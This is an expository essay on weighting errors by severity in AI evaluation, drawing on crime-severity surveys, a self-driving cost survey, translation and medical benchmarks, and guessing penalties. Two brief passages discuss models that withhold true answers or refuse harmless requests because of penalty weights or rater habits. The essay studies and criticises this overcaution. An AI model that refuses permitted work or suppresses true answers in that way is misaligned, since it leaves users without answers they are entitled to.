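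Criminologists have the same problem. In *The National Survey of Crime Severity* (1985), the US Bureau of Justice Statistics points out that 100 extra pickpocketings raise the ordinary crime rate as much as 100 extra murders do. Murders should clearly count for more, but it is hard to say how much more.

### Rating scales and magnitude estimation

The simplest method is to have people rate each mistake on a fixed scale, say from 0 to 4. Using the ratings as weights assumes that the steps are equal and that everyone uses the scale the same way, but some people favour the ends and others the middle. The top rating also limits the weights. If the mildest mistake gets a 1, no mistake can count more than four times as much, and a rater who has given a crude joke a 4 can't rate a death threat any higher.

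Magnitude estimation sets no upper limit on ratings. Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang borrowed the method from laboratory studies of how bright or loud things seem. In 1964 they published a scale of crime seriousness based on ratings of 141 offences by nearly 800 students, police officers and judges in Pennsylvania. Akman, Normandeau and Turner (1967), in *The Measurement of Delinquency in Canada*, repeated the exercise with 14 offences and 2,745 people. They told participants that a standard offence, stealing an unlocked car and abandoning it undamaged, scored 10. An offence that seemed twice as serious should get 20, and one that seemed half as serious, 5. Participants could give any number above zero.

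| Offence | Average score among Canadian students |
|---|---|
| Theft of $5 | 5.7 |
| Armed robbery of $5, nobody hurt | 29.9 |
| Theft of $5,000 | 31.9 |
| Injury that puts the victim in hospital | 49.1 |
| Rape | 84.4 |
| Injury that kills the victim | 196.9 |

Different groups scored the offences similarly. When the researchers plotted one group's scores against another's on logarithmic axes, the points fell close to a straight line, with correlations above 0.9. The slope of the line measures how closely the groups agree about ratios. The slope for men compared with women was 1.09, so if women considered one offence 30 times as serious as another, men would typically consider it about 41 times as serious.

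However, these ratios make poor exchange rates between offenses. The fatal injury scored about 35 times as much as the theft of $5, but hardly anyone would choose one death over 36 such thefts. Stealing $5,000 scored less than six times as much as stealing $5, so a thousand $5 thefts would count for far more than one $5,000 theft. The participants seem to have reported how serious each act felt, and that feeling grows much more slowly than the damage.

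The American survey had the same problem on a larger scale. In 1977, 60,000 people each compared 25 crimes with the theft of a bicycle, and the researchers combined their answers into scores for 204 crimes. Planting a bomb that kills 20 people scored 72.1, and planting one that kills one person scored 43.9, so the other 19 deaths raised the score by only about two-thirds. Skipping school scored 0.2, which would make about 220 truancies as bad as the bomb that kills one person. A bomb that injured 20 people scored slightly less than a bomb that injured one person. The Bureau of Justice Statistics suggests this may be because nobody saw the whole list, so some people who rated one version never saw the other.

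Evaluators could instead ask people directly how many terriers labelled as the wrong breed would be as bad as one person labelled a gorilla. This matches how the weighted score trades one kind of error against another. But people have little practice with such questions, and some will say that no number would be enough, which amounts to an infinite weight.

### Choosing the best and worst

People find it easier to compare things than to put numbers on them. In best-worst scaling, raters see a few items at a time, usually four, and pick the two extremes. If a rater picks A as the most offensive of four comments and D as the least, those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C.

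Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Ruddit* to score 6,000 Reddit comments. Each comment appeared in eight different sets of four, and six people judged each set, giving 48 judgments per comment. A comment's score is the share of judgments in which people picked it as the most offensive minus the share in which they picked it as the least. A comment picked as the most offensive in 30 of its 48 judgments and the least offensive in 6 would score 0.5. When the researchers split the judgments randomly into two halves and scored each half separately, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88.

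Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with rating scales for scoring how positive or negative pieces of text are. With the same number of judgments, best-worst scaling gave significantly more reliable scores.

But reliable scores aren't necessarily usable as weights. If everyone agrees which of four comments is the worst, their choices will be the same whether it is slightly worse than the others or a million times worse. The gap between two comments' scores reflects how often people disagree about which is worse, and more disagreement means a smaller gap. The scores also depend on which other comments are in the collection. If the researchers had added a thousand vile comments, the scores of many others would have fallen, though their wording hadn't changed. Best-worst scaling is therefore a good way to rank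 mistakes by severity, but evaluators need another method to find out how many minor mistakes equal a grave one.

### Agreement about outrage, disagreement about dollars

A study of punitive damages shows how much the form of the question matters. Punitive damages are money a court makes a wrongdoer pay on top of compensation, as punishment. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) report that people substantially agreed about how outrageous a defendant's conduct was and how severely to punish it, but judged much more erratically how much money to award.

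Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, describe the same experiment in more detail. With funding from Exxon, they recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county. They wrote ten short stories about customers who were injured and sued a company, then varied the size of the company and sometimes the seriousness of the injury to make 28 versions. Each participant judged ten cases. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how much it deserved punishment, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group chose a sum in dollars. In every case the company already owed $200,000 in compensation.

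The researchers then simulated juries. For each case, a computer drew 12 answers at random and took the median as the verdict. They repeated this for all 28 versions to get a full set of verdicts, then compared that set with others produced in the same way.

| What the jurors judged | Correlation between sets of 12-person juries | Correlation between sets of 30-person juries |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
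| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Punitive damages in dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In the case with the highest punishment rating, the median award was $2 million, but 95% of the simulated juries' awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million.

The researchers' explanation is that the dollar scale has no top and no agreed reference point. Psychologists call such a reference point a modulus, and the car theft with a score of 10 was one. Without a modulus, each person invents a starting point. One observer might give two lights brightness scores of 200 and 500, while another gives them 10 and 25. Both observers consider the second light 2.5 times as bright as the first.

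This kind of disagreement matters less for severity weights than for lawsuits, where a company has to pay the actual sum. Evaluators need only the ratios between the weights. If each rater judges many mistakes, evaluators can divide all of a rater's numbers by the number that rater gave to a standard mistake, which cancels out the differences in starting point.

Deciding which ratios to believe is harder. Two of the cases against large companies had average punishment ratings of 2.38 and 5.14, which would make the graver case count about twice as much as the milder one. Their median awards were $200,000 and $2 million, which would make it count ten times as much.

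Sunstein and colleagues propose having juries rate the punishment from 0 to 6 and converting the rating into dollars with a formula fitted to the whole sample's answers. In the typical case, this more than halved the error in estimating the award the whole sample would favour. Evaluators could do the same with small panels of raters and one shared conversion curve. This would make their weights consistent, but the curve would still be based on numbers that people found so difficult to give directly.

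The way judgments are collected also affects the weights. People who saw a case on its own tended to rate it near the middle of the scale, while people who had seen other cases spread their ratings out more. Discussion has an even larger effect. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a later study in which about 3,000 people judged cases privately and then deliberated in groups of six. The groups became harsher than their median member about serious cases and more lenient about mild ones. In 27% of the dollar cases, the group's award was at least as high as the highest any member had favoured beforehand. A panel that deliberates will therefore tend to produce a wider range of weights than the same people polled separately.

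### A public survey for self-driving cars

Chan and colleagues surveyed the public online to get a cost matrix. Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people answered 5,045 questions about how bad it would be for a self-driving car to confuse one thing with another. Each question showed a street scene with one object highlighted. The researchers had sorted everything in the scenes into six categories: drivable surfaces, other surfaces, static objects, signs and signals, people, and moving objects such as cars.

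Participants moved five sliders for the highlighted object, one for each category that the car might mistake it for. The standard mistake was confusing a car with a bus, which counted as 1. The other positions were 10, 100 and so on up to 1,000,000, with descriptions running from "nearly harmless" to "fatal". Participants were randomly assigned to imagine being either a passenger in the car or someone outside it.

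The researchers averaged the powers of ten to fill in a table of 30 confusions. They made separate tables for the two perspectives and for women and men. They then used each table with the expected-cost rule in a network that labels every pixel of a street image. They counted a person as overlooked unless the network correctly labelled more than half of that person's area. The last two columns of the table cover people within the car's braking distance at 50 and 30 km/h.

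| Who set the costs | Cost of taking a person for a drivable surface | People overlooked within 46.5 m | People overlooked within 20.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Passengers" | 10^4.74 (about 55,000) | 534 | 77 |
| "Outsiders" | 10^5.51 (about 324,000) | 607 | 82 |
| Men | 10^4.60 (about 40,000) | 550 | 79 |
| Women | 10^5.65 (about 447,000) | 599 | 81 |
| Nobody (all mistakes cost 1) | 1 | 745 | 90 |

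Neither difference between groups is likely to be due to chance. When the researchers randomly reassigned the answers, about 0.5% of the reassignments produced a difference as large as that between passengers and outsiders, and none produced a difference as large as that between women and men.

The network overlooked fewer people with any of the four groups' error weights than with equal weights, but it also produced more false alarms. With the passengers' weights, 85.0% of the area it labelled as people was correct, compared with 88.2% with equal weights. A standard measure of how well the labels matched the whole scene fell from 90.0% with equal weights to 81.6% with the average weights of all participants.

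Outsiders and women considered it worse to miss a person than other participants did, yet their weights led to more missed people. They had also assigned higher costs to the opposite mistake, taking something else for a person, and the expected-cost rule depends only on the ratios between costs. Suppose missing a person costs 100,000 and a false alarm costs 1,000. If the only possible answers are "person" and "not a person", the car should act as if it sees a person whenever the probability is above about 1%. If a more cautious participant raises the two costs to 400,000 and 10,000, the threshold rises to about 2.4%, and the car misses more people. Participants who pushed every slider to the right may have wanted a safer car, but their answers made it less likely to detect people.

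The effect was also small compared with the weights. Treating a missed person as tens of thousands of times worse reduced the number overlooked within 46.5 metres by at most 28%. The network had presumably given many of the people it still missed an extremely low probability of being people.

Participants rated the survey's difficulty at 3.04 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant "challenging". One participant wanted school grades or a scale from 1 to 10, which would have been easier but couldn't have expressed a ratio of a million. The slider's midpoint was 1,000, and unsure participants may have drifted towards it, as people do on ordinary rating scales. The outsiders had to imagine their perspective because their pictures were also taken from inside the car. Chan and colleagues suggest that future surveys show people what their costs would lead the car to do.

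### Whose judgments count

The choice of average determines how much influence a minority has. Suppose nine people give a mistake a weight of 10 and one person gives it a million. The median is 10. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents when the weights are written as powers of ten, is about 32. The ordinary mean is about 100,000. If the mistake is an insult to a tenth of the population, the people it insults have almost no influence on the median or geometric mean, but the ordinary mean lets one rater outvote the other nine, even if that rater misread the question.

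One argument for the ordinary mean is that, if each rater is equally likely to be right, it gives the expected severity of an error, which is what a program needs when the true severity is uncertain. The argument is weaker if the raters are estimating different things. For example, nine people may correctly report that a word doesn't hurt them, and a tenth may correctly report that it does.

The damages study found little disagreement between groups. Average punishment ratings correlated at 0.96 or higher between people of different races, incomes, ages and levels of education. Women ranked the cases almost exactly as men did but were somewhat more severe. However, all the cases were about injured customers, and Sunstein and colleagues warn that groups might differ more over civil rights. In the crime survey, white people generally gave higher scores than Black people and people of other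 races, and victims gave higher scores than non-victims.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studied AI-generated images involving bias, sex or violence. A varied crowd had rated how harmful each image was from 0 to 4, and trained raters had marked the images safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. For each demographic group in the crowd, the researchers measured how steadily the share of unsafe images rose with the group's scores, and how often an unsafe image got a higher score than a safe one.

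Judged against the guidelines, groups of Latino and East Asian raters could tell safe images from unsafe ones about as well as the other groups, but a higher score from them was a less reliable sign of a worse image than one from any other group. When the researchers used the rest of the crowd as the standard instead, groups of Black raters did worst on both measures, though they hadn't stood out against the guidelines. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may miss severity as historically marginalised groups perceive it, while the guidelines may have been written with those groups in mind.

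They found similar divisions in toxicity ratings of 107,620 online comments. Raters aged 18 to 24 agreed most closely with the crowd. Groups for whom religion was important agreed less, and so did LGBTQ groups.

These measures can't show which group is right, because nobody has an independent measure of how severe an image or comment is. A company that kept only the raters who matched the crowd would lose some of the people best placed to recognise an insult. Mishra and colleagues say nobody should use their measures to exclude groups. They suggest choosing the most responsive raters within each group, but this could still favour those who agree with the company's chosen standard.

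### Objections to using offence as a standard

One objection is that raters who are asked how outrageous a mistake is may not consider how much harm it did. In the damages study, when the researchers made the customer's injury worse but left the company's behaviour the same, outrage did not change. Punishment ratings rose slightly, and the average award rose from about $730,000 to $1.17 million. Sunstein also reports that people's preferred punishments didn't depend on how likely the wrongdoer was to be caught. Raters might therefore fail to give extra weight to mistakes that users can't detect, such as a wrong dose that looks normal.

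Some datasets combine danger and rudeness in a single score. Hada and colleagues told their raters that offensive language included hurtful or intentionally harmful comments, bullying, name-calling and expressions of anger. A high score could therefore mean that a comment was dangerous or merely rude.

Evaluators can keep separate scores for harm and offence. Suppose one chatbot gives 20 insulting answers and 1 dangerous one in a test, and another gives 2 insulting answers and 3 dangerous ones. A hospital would probably choose the first, and a company that writes greeting cards might choose the second. The choice depends on whether a dangerous answer is worse than nine insulting ones, which a single score would hide. Experts could judge the harm, and the people an answer describes could judge the insult. But a program that has to pick an answer would still need to combine the scores, because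 the expected-cost rule uses one number. The program could instead rule out any answer whose expected harm is above a limit and choose the least offensive of the rest, though someone would still have to set the limit.

Another objection is that majorities can use severity weights to enforce taboos. Chan and colleagues warn that following the majority's moral intuitions could lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities. Suppose a photo service operates in a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality, and raters there say that labelling two brothers "couple" is 1,000 times as bad as labelling a brother and sister that way. If the milder mistake has a weight of 1 and showing no label has a weight of 0.1, the service needs to be 90% sure before it labels a man and a woman a couple, but 99.99% sure before it labels two men. Many gay couples would then be unable to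 find their wedding photographs by searching, because the service would have left them unlabelled.

Evaluators might get better weights by asking raters how bad a mistake would be for the people in the picture, rather than how much it offends the raters themselves. They could also ask about the reverse mistake, labelling a gay couple "brothers". If most raters consider that harmless but gay couples don't, this suggests that the weights reflect a taboo.

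Developers can also decide which distinctions are acceptable before asking the public for numbers. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected over 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare, including choices between executives and homeless people. Critics cited by Chan and colleagues argue that merely building such distinctions into a car could violate basic human rights. A German ethics commission took a similar view in 2017. It said cars should accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people, but prohibited weighing one victim against another.

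Leaving all costs equal doesn't avoid the problem, because the driving survey suggests that hardly anyone considers all mistakes equally bad.

Severity weights may also suppress outputs that are true but unwelcome. As with the photo labels, a program may withhold correct answers even when they carry no penalty. Suppose a chatbot is 99.9% sure that a national hero owned slaves. If the penalty is 1,000 for saying so falsely and 0.1 for silence, the expected penalty for answering is 1, so the chatbot says nothing. One remedy is to set a realistic penalty for silence. If the penalty for leaving a student's question unanswered is 5, the chatbot should answer.

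This remedy works only if someone has checked which answers are true. The people who rated the Reddit comments judged offensiveness, not accuracy, so a model trained to avoid high scores would learn to avoid offensive truths along with offensive falsehoods. Mishra and colleagues warn that raters' habits, such as favouring the ends of a scale, can also carry over into training and lead models to refuse harmless requests.

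The weight for offence has to depend on what the user asked for as well as on whether the answer is true. A photo app that labels someone's holiday picture "obese" may be right, but the person still has good reason to object because they didn't ask. If developers applied the offence weights only to false answers, a true label of this kind would go unpenalised. A patient who asks a medical chatbot whether their weight is a health risk, however, needs an honest answer.

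## Evaluations that weight errors by severity

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have weighted errors by severity for years, mostly with the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework. More recently, evaluators have graded the severity of errors in text recognition, medical advice and answers to factual questions.

### Translation

In MQM, a rater marks each error in a translation and records its type and severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, proposed weights that researchers still use. A minor error, such as awkward phrasing, counts 1, but a minor punctuation error counts 0.1. A major error, which gets the meaning or grammar wrong, counts 5. A passage too garbled to pick out individual errors counts 25. Raters mark at most five errors in each segment, which is usually a sentence, so 25 is also the worst score a segment can get.

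Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking of systems stable with telling the systems apart. The weights therefore don't measure how bad anyone thinks the errors are. They left out the "critical" level found in many versions of MQM because they expected it to be too subjective.

They then had professional translators mark the work of leading systems from WMT, an annual translation competition, along with some human translations. The rankings changed greatly. For Chinese to English, the competition's crowd workers had ranked a human translation last out of nine, but the professionals ranked it second out of ten, behind another human translation.

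The weights had little to do with the change in rankings. Dividing the published scores for major errors by five shows roughly what would happen if major and minor errors counted the same. The human translations would stay at the top and the weakest system at the bottom, and only closely matched systems would change places. The rankings probably changed mainly because professionals were looking for specific errors, while the crowd workers had given overall ratings. The weights do widen the gap between people and machines. For Chinese to English, the best system's penalty was 43% higher than the average human translation's, compared with about 23% higher under equal weights. Scores also depended on who did the marking. The harshest of the six professionals who marked the English translations gave an average penalty 1.8 times that of the most lenient.

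Evaluators still disagree about how to treat the gravest errors. *REBEAL* (2026) uses the 2021 weights and counts critical errors as major. Under those weights, turning a greeting into a racial slur would probably count 5, the same as a serious grammatical mistake. *LQM* (2026) gives a critical error a weight of 25. The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation uses multipliers of 50, 150 and 1,500, according to its *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), so one critical error counts as much as ten major ones instead of five. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), which concerns memes, drops the critical level because it made no meaningful difference in fluent translations.

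WMT has mostly moved to a simpler method. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi (2025) reports that professional annotators used MQM for only two language pairs. For the rest they used Error Span Annotation, in which annotators mark errors as minor or major and then give the segment an overall score from 0 to 100.

*In the Blind* (2026) analyses results from the 2026 competition, which show how much can depend on the weight given to a major error. Human translations written from scratch averaged 1.22 marked errors per segment, 0.30 of them major. Machine translations that people had corrected averaged 0.81, 0.36 of them major. The table gives the total penalty per segment when a minor error counts as 1.

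| Weight of a major error | Written from scratch | Machine translation corrected by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 2.42 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.92 | 4.05 |

The corrected translations score better if a major error has a weight below about 8, and worse if the weight is higher. The annotators marked partly different texts for the two groups, so we can't tell from these figures which kind of translation is better.

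Automatic raters are cheaper than professionals but miss more of the serious errors. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a human evaluator found 65.3% of the major errors that experts had marked, while GEMBA-MQM, which uses a language model to mark errors, found 39.6%. A system can therefore score well because the automatic rater missed its worst errors.

### Text recognition

Software that reads text from images usually gets a character error rate. This is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, keep this formula but multiply each correction by a severity between 0 and 1:

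severity-weighted rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_q) / m,

where s₁ to s_q are the severities of the q corrections and m is the number of characters in the correct text. If every severity is 1, this is the ordinary rate. In one of their examples, a line of 35 characters needs six corrections, so its ordinary rate is 17.1%. The six severities add up to only 1.90, so the weighted rate is 5.4%.

A language model judges each error in the context of its line, using five levels.

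| Severity | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cosmetic, such as an extra space |
| 0.25 | An obvious slip that the context corrects |
| 0.5 | A plausible alternative that a reader may notice |
| 0.75 | An error that a reader can detect but not repair |
| 1 | A false reading that looks perfect |

A program that reads "strategically" as "strategicallv" makes an obvious error. Reading the agency name AGFD as ACFD also changes one letter, but the reader has no way of knowing. In the earlier experiment with the shoppers' sentences, people overlooked many errors that weren't obvious. This scale gives such errors the highest weight.

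The judge's severity ratings were a good guide to which errors to check first. Readers of English, Vietnamese and Chinese rated the severity of about 85 single errors in each language. Checking the tenth of errors that the judge rated worst would catch 81% to 92% of the damage in the tenth that readers rated worst. Choosing which tenth to check by the ordinary rate would catch 29% to 55%.

The weights were less useful for scoring whole transcriptions. A simplified, unweighted error rate that ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation matched readers' ratings as well as the weighted rate or slightly better. Nguyen and Zang also chose pairs of transcriptions that the ordinary and weighted rates ranked in opposite orders. Readers agreed with the weighted rate on 71% of the English pairs and 78% of the Chinese ones, compared with 58% and 60% for the simplified rate. In Vietnamese the weighted and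 simplified rates did about equally well. Nguyen and Zang recommend the simplified rate for the overall score, and the weighted rate for finding errors and for comparing transcriptions that the simplified rate can't separate.

The worst level matters more for newer software. EasyOCR, an older type of program, might read "by" as "bv", which a spelling checker would catch. Vision-language models more often produce real words, such as "has" for "had". Where a vision-language model and EasyOCR made the same number of errors on a line, the model's errors were more severe in Chinese and Vietnamese but less severe in English, French and Spanish.

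The scale covers a narrow range, so a misread dose on a prescription can count no more than four obvious typos. It also measures only whether a reader could notice and repair an error. A wrong name on an old concert poster and a wrong dose can both score 1, although only the wrong dose could kill someone.

### Medical advice

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) grade errors by the harm they could do to a patient. Their benchmark has 100 cases based on questions doctors had sent to specialists. Each case also has ten variants, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice. Three physicians independently rated every plausible action for a case from 1 to 9. Ratings of 9, 8 and 7 mean that leaving the action out could do severe, moderate and mild harm, respectively. Ratings of 1, 2 and 3 mean that taking the action could do severe, moderate and mild harm. Ratings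 of 4 to 6 are for actions whose benefits and risks are unclear.

A mild error has a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24. As with the translation weights, the researchers chose these values because they kept the ranking of systems stable, so the values don't mean that 24 mild harms are as bad as a severe one. A program based on language models compares each system's advice with the physicians' ratings. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

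Suppose a case has six necessary actions. Omitting the first could cause severe harm, omitting the second moderate harm, and omitting any of the other four mild harm. A chatbot that recommends all but the first covers five of the six actions, or 83%. When the actions are weighted by severity, it earns only 12 of 36 points, or 33%.

In tests of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a count of false statements would not have included. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who always recommends doing nothing. This adviser never suggests a dangerous treatment, but could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested.

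The severe-harm figures depend on how the researchers handled disagreement. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians said so, and otherwise it dropped to moderate. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) instead keeps the more severe label when two raters disagree. If two physicians called an error severe and the third called it moderate, the error would have a weight of 8 under the first rule and 24 under the second. The first rule prevents one alarmed physician from dominating a score, but it can hide a danger that only one of them recognised.

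These figures are also not rates of actual injury. The grading program counted as omitted some actions that a system had only implied, and a doctor might have supplied what was missing.

### A distribution instead of a score

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) argues that evaluators should report how a model's errors are distributed across levels of severity. The study put 10,000 factual questions to 21 models with downloadable weights. Two other language models scored each answer for severity from 0 to 4 in half-point steps, with a third consulted when they differed by more than a point. Getting someone's middle name wrong in an otherwise correct answer scores 1, getting the year of a major event wrong scores 2, citing the wrong law in answer to a legal question scores 3, and inventing a court case scores 4.

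Wang assigns no weights to these levels. Instead, the study borrows a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes, in which small ones are common and large ones rare:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m,

where N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. The number b describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get worse. If b is 1, errors of at least severity 3 are ten times rarer than errors of at least severity 2. If b is 0.5, they are only about three times rarer.

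The study's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both answered 58.6% of the questions wrongly. DeepSeek had a b of 0.655 and Ministral a b of 1.122. The study's own counts don't support the conclusion these values suggest, that DeepSeek's errors were much more often grave. The table gives the counts for these two models and two others with nearly the same error rate, based on about 4,000 questions per model.

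| Errors per million questions | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B | Mistral Medium 3 | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 1.5 or more | 150,125 | 208,218 | 296,137 | 122,061 |
| Severity 2 or more | 69,424 | 99,975 | 160,566 | 56,278 |
| Severity 2.5 or more | 11,028 | 18,291 | 18,177 | 10,755 |
| Severity 3 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 | 7,574 | 3,252 |
| Severity 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 | 505 | 250 |

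DeepSeek and Ministral made the same number of errors of severity 3 or more, about 17 each. Ministral made more errors at the other levels, although its b suggests that it is the safer model.

The difference in b comes mostly from where the fitted line starts. Wang's program chose a starting point for each model separately. On the full 10,000 questions, where the error rates were 58.0% and 59.3%, it fitted DeepSeek's line to all 5,548 of DeepSeek's errors, but Ministral's only to the 231 errors of severity 2.5 or more. If both lines start at 2.5, Wang's formula gives b values of about 0.93 and 1.12 from the counts in the table. These values are based on only 44 and 73 errors, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

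Other pairs better support the general claim that models with the same error rate can differ in how bad their errors are. Mistral Medium 3 and Qwen3-Next-80B had almost the same error rate, but Mistral Medium 3 made more than twice as many errors of severity 3 or more. When Wang compared such counts directly on the full set, 58 pairs of models with similar error rates differed significantly, even after correcting for multiple comparisons. However, b is not a reliable way to show these differences.

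The automated judges are another weakness. Wang checked 340 answers that the judges had scored 2 and found that 33.5% deserved 0 or 0.5. In a separate check of 100 answers, the judges gave 2.5 or more to every answer that a person scored that high, but the person agreed with fewer than one in five of the judges' scores at that level. The counts of grave errors in the table are therefore probably too high. Three people who scored 519 answers agreed well with one another, and the values of b from their scores ranked 15 models much as the judges' scores did. But they scored only about 35 answers per model, too few to measure rare errors. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study from another setting in which different language models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores.

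The rankings also depended on details of the method. When Wang merged the nine levels of severity into seven, the new ranking of models by b correlated with the original at only 0.43. With five levels, the correlation was 0.16. Larger models of the standard type seemed to have relatively more grave errors when each model had its own starting point (a correlation of −0.56 between size and b), but relatively fewer when the starting point was fixed at 1.5 (+0.84). Wang argues that both results are true, because the first describes the gravest errors and the second describes the bulk of them. That is possible, but a developer checking whether a larger model would be safer could get either answer, depending on the choice of starting point.

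Wang also tested whether small errors on easy questions could predict the number of grave errors on hard ones. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number for only four of the 21 models, and too low for the other 17. Evaluators who want to know how often a model makes grave errors will have to look for them directly.

### Penalties for guessing

To stop tests from rewarding guesses, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

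t / (1 − t) points.

A model with a probability p of being right can then expect p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) points from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than t, the required confidence, so the model does best by answering in exactly those cases. A required confidence of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. This scoring applies the expected-cost rule with the same penalty for every wrong answer.

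AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, takes away a point for each wrong answer and none for declining. The firm also reports how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) lists this rate as 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) lists it as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

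A low guessing rate doesn't make a model better overall, because the model may also answer fewer questions correctly. Suppose one model answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. The table gives their scores per 100 questions.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Knows more, guesses often | Knows less, rarely guesses |
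|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 36.4 | 37.6 |
| 3 | −10.8 | 32.8 |
| 9 | −152.4 | 18.4 |

With no penalty, the first model is far ahead, and with a penalty of 1, the two models score almost the same. A model told about a higher penalty might guess less, so the first model could do better than the lower rows suggest.

These penalties still treat all wrong answers alike. Suppose a chatbot is 80% sure of the right dose of a drug and the penalty is 3. The scoring favors answering, whether the other 20% is for a slightly smaller dose or a fatal one. Evaluators could require more confidence for questions about drugs, but this would also discourage answers whose likely errors are harmless. To separate the two kinds of error, evaluators need to set a penalty for each wrong answer, as in a cost matrix.

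A score of zero for declining isn't always right either. In the medical benchmark, saying nothing was the most dangerous policy of all.

### How many tests a rare error needs

Severity weights matter most for grave, rare errors, but these are hard to measure. If a model makes a certain error with probability p on each test, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so if n tests turn up no error, evaluators can be 95% confident that the error rate is below that value.

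Showing that a grave error happens less than once in 100,000 answers would require 300,000 tests without one. If one error occurred, supporting the same claim would require about 474,000 tests. DeepSeek-V3.2, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Next-80B each answered about 4,000 questions without ever inventing a large part of an answer, the worst level on Wang's scale. This shows only that each model's rate of such errors was probably below about one in 1,300.

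A weighted score has the same problem. Suppose a grave error has a weight of 1,000 and happens once in 10,000 answers. On average it adds 1,000 × 0.0001, or 0.1, to the mean score. The standard deviation for a single answer is about 1,000 × √0.0001, or 10, so the standard error for a test of 10,000 answers is about 10/√10,000, or 0.1, which is as large as the average contribution itself. There is a 37% chance that the test contains no grave errors and the score doesn't change, a 37% chance that it contains one and the score rises by 0.1, and a 26% chance that it contains more.

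Ordinary errors are much easier to measure. If 5% of the answers contain an error with a weight of 1, these errors add 0.05 to the mean score, with a standard error of about 0.002. Most of the difference between two models' weighted scores could then result from one of them happening to make a grave error during the test.

A higher weight doesn't make the estimate more precise relative to its size, because it increases the grave error's contribution and its standard error by the same factor. Evaluators need to observe more errors, which usually takes more tests. Reducing the standard error from 0.1 to 0.01 would take a million tests. Even if one model made the grave error half as often as another, evaluators would need about 240,000 tests of each for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

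These figures also assume that the tests are independent. Wu and colleagues found that a system's results on variants of the same medical case were strongly correlated. By a standard formula, their 1,100 items provide about as much information as 116 to 183 unrelated cases, so rewording one case many times is a poor substitute for finding more cases.

An automated judge's mistakes can also far outnumber the rare errors it is meant to find. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a grave error, and the judge catches every grave error but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000. It would flag about ten harmless answers for every grave error. People can check the flagged answers quickly. But if the judge also misses some grave errors, people would have to read a large sample of the unflagged answers to find out.

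### Targeted tests, full distributions and hard limits

One remedy is to test where grave errors are likely. Suppose a photo app gives insulting labels to one in 100 portraits taken in poor light, and that these portraits make up 1% of its pictures but receive almost all of its insulting labels. A random sample of 10,000 pictures would contain about one insulting label, while a sample of 10,000 portraits in poor light would contain about 100. Evaluators could then estimate the rate for these portraits to within about 10%, and multiply it by 1% to get an overall rate of about one in 10,000.

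A targeted test doesn't directly measure how often the error happens in ordinary use. If evaluators don't know whether dim portraits make up 0.5% or 2% of the pictures, the overall rate could be anywhere from one in 20,000 to one in 5,000. The test also misses errors that nobody thought to test for. A set of dim portraits would not have revealed that Flickr's software tagged the gates of Dachau "jungle gym".

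Another remedy is to report the number of errors at each level of severity, with the uncertainty in each. A hospital and a greeting-card company could then apply their own weights to the same results. Readers could also see when a good overall score depends on a very low count of grave errors, which might be due to luck. One drawback is that there may be no single winner, and some buyers will go back to the plain error rate because it is simpler. Reducing the distribution to one number such as b restores a ranking, but it can also mislead, as the comparison of DeepSeek and Ministral shows. Reporting the full distribution also does not make the counts of the most severe errors more precise.

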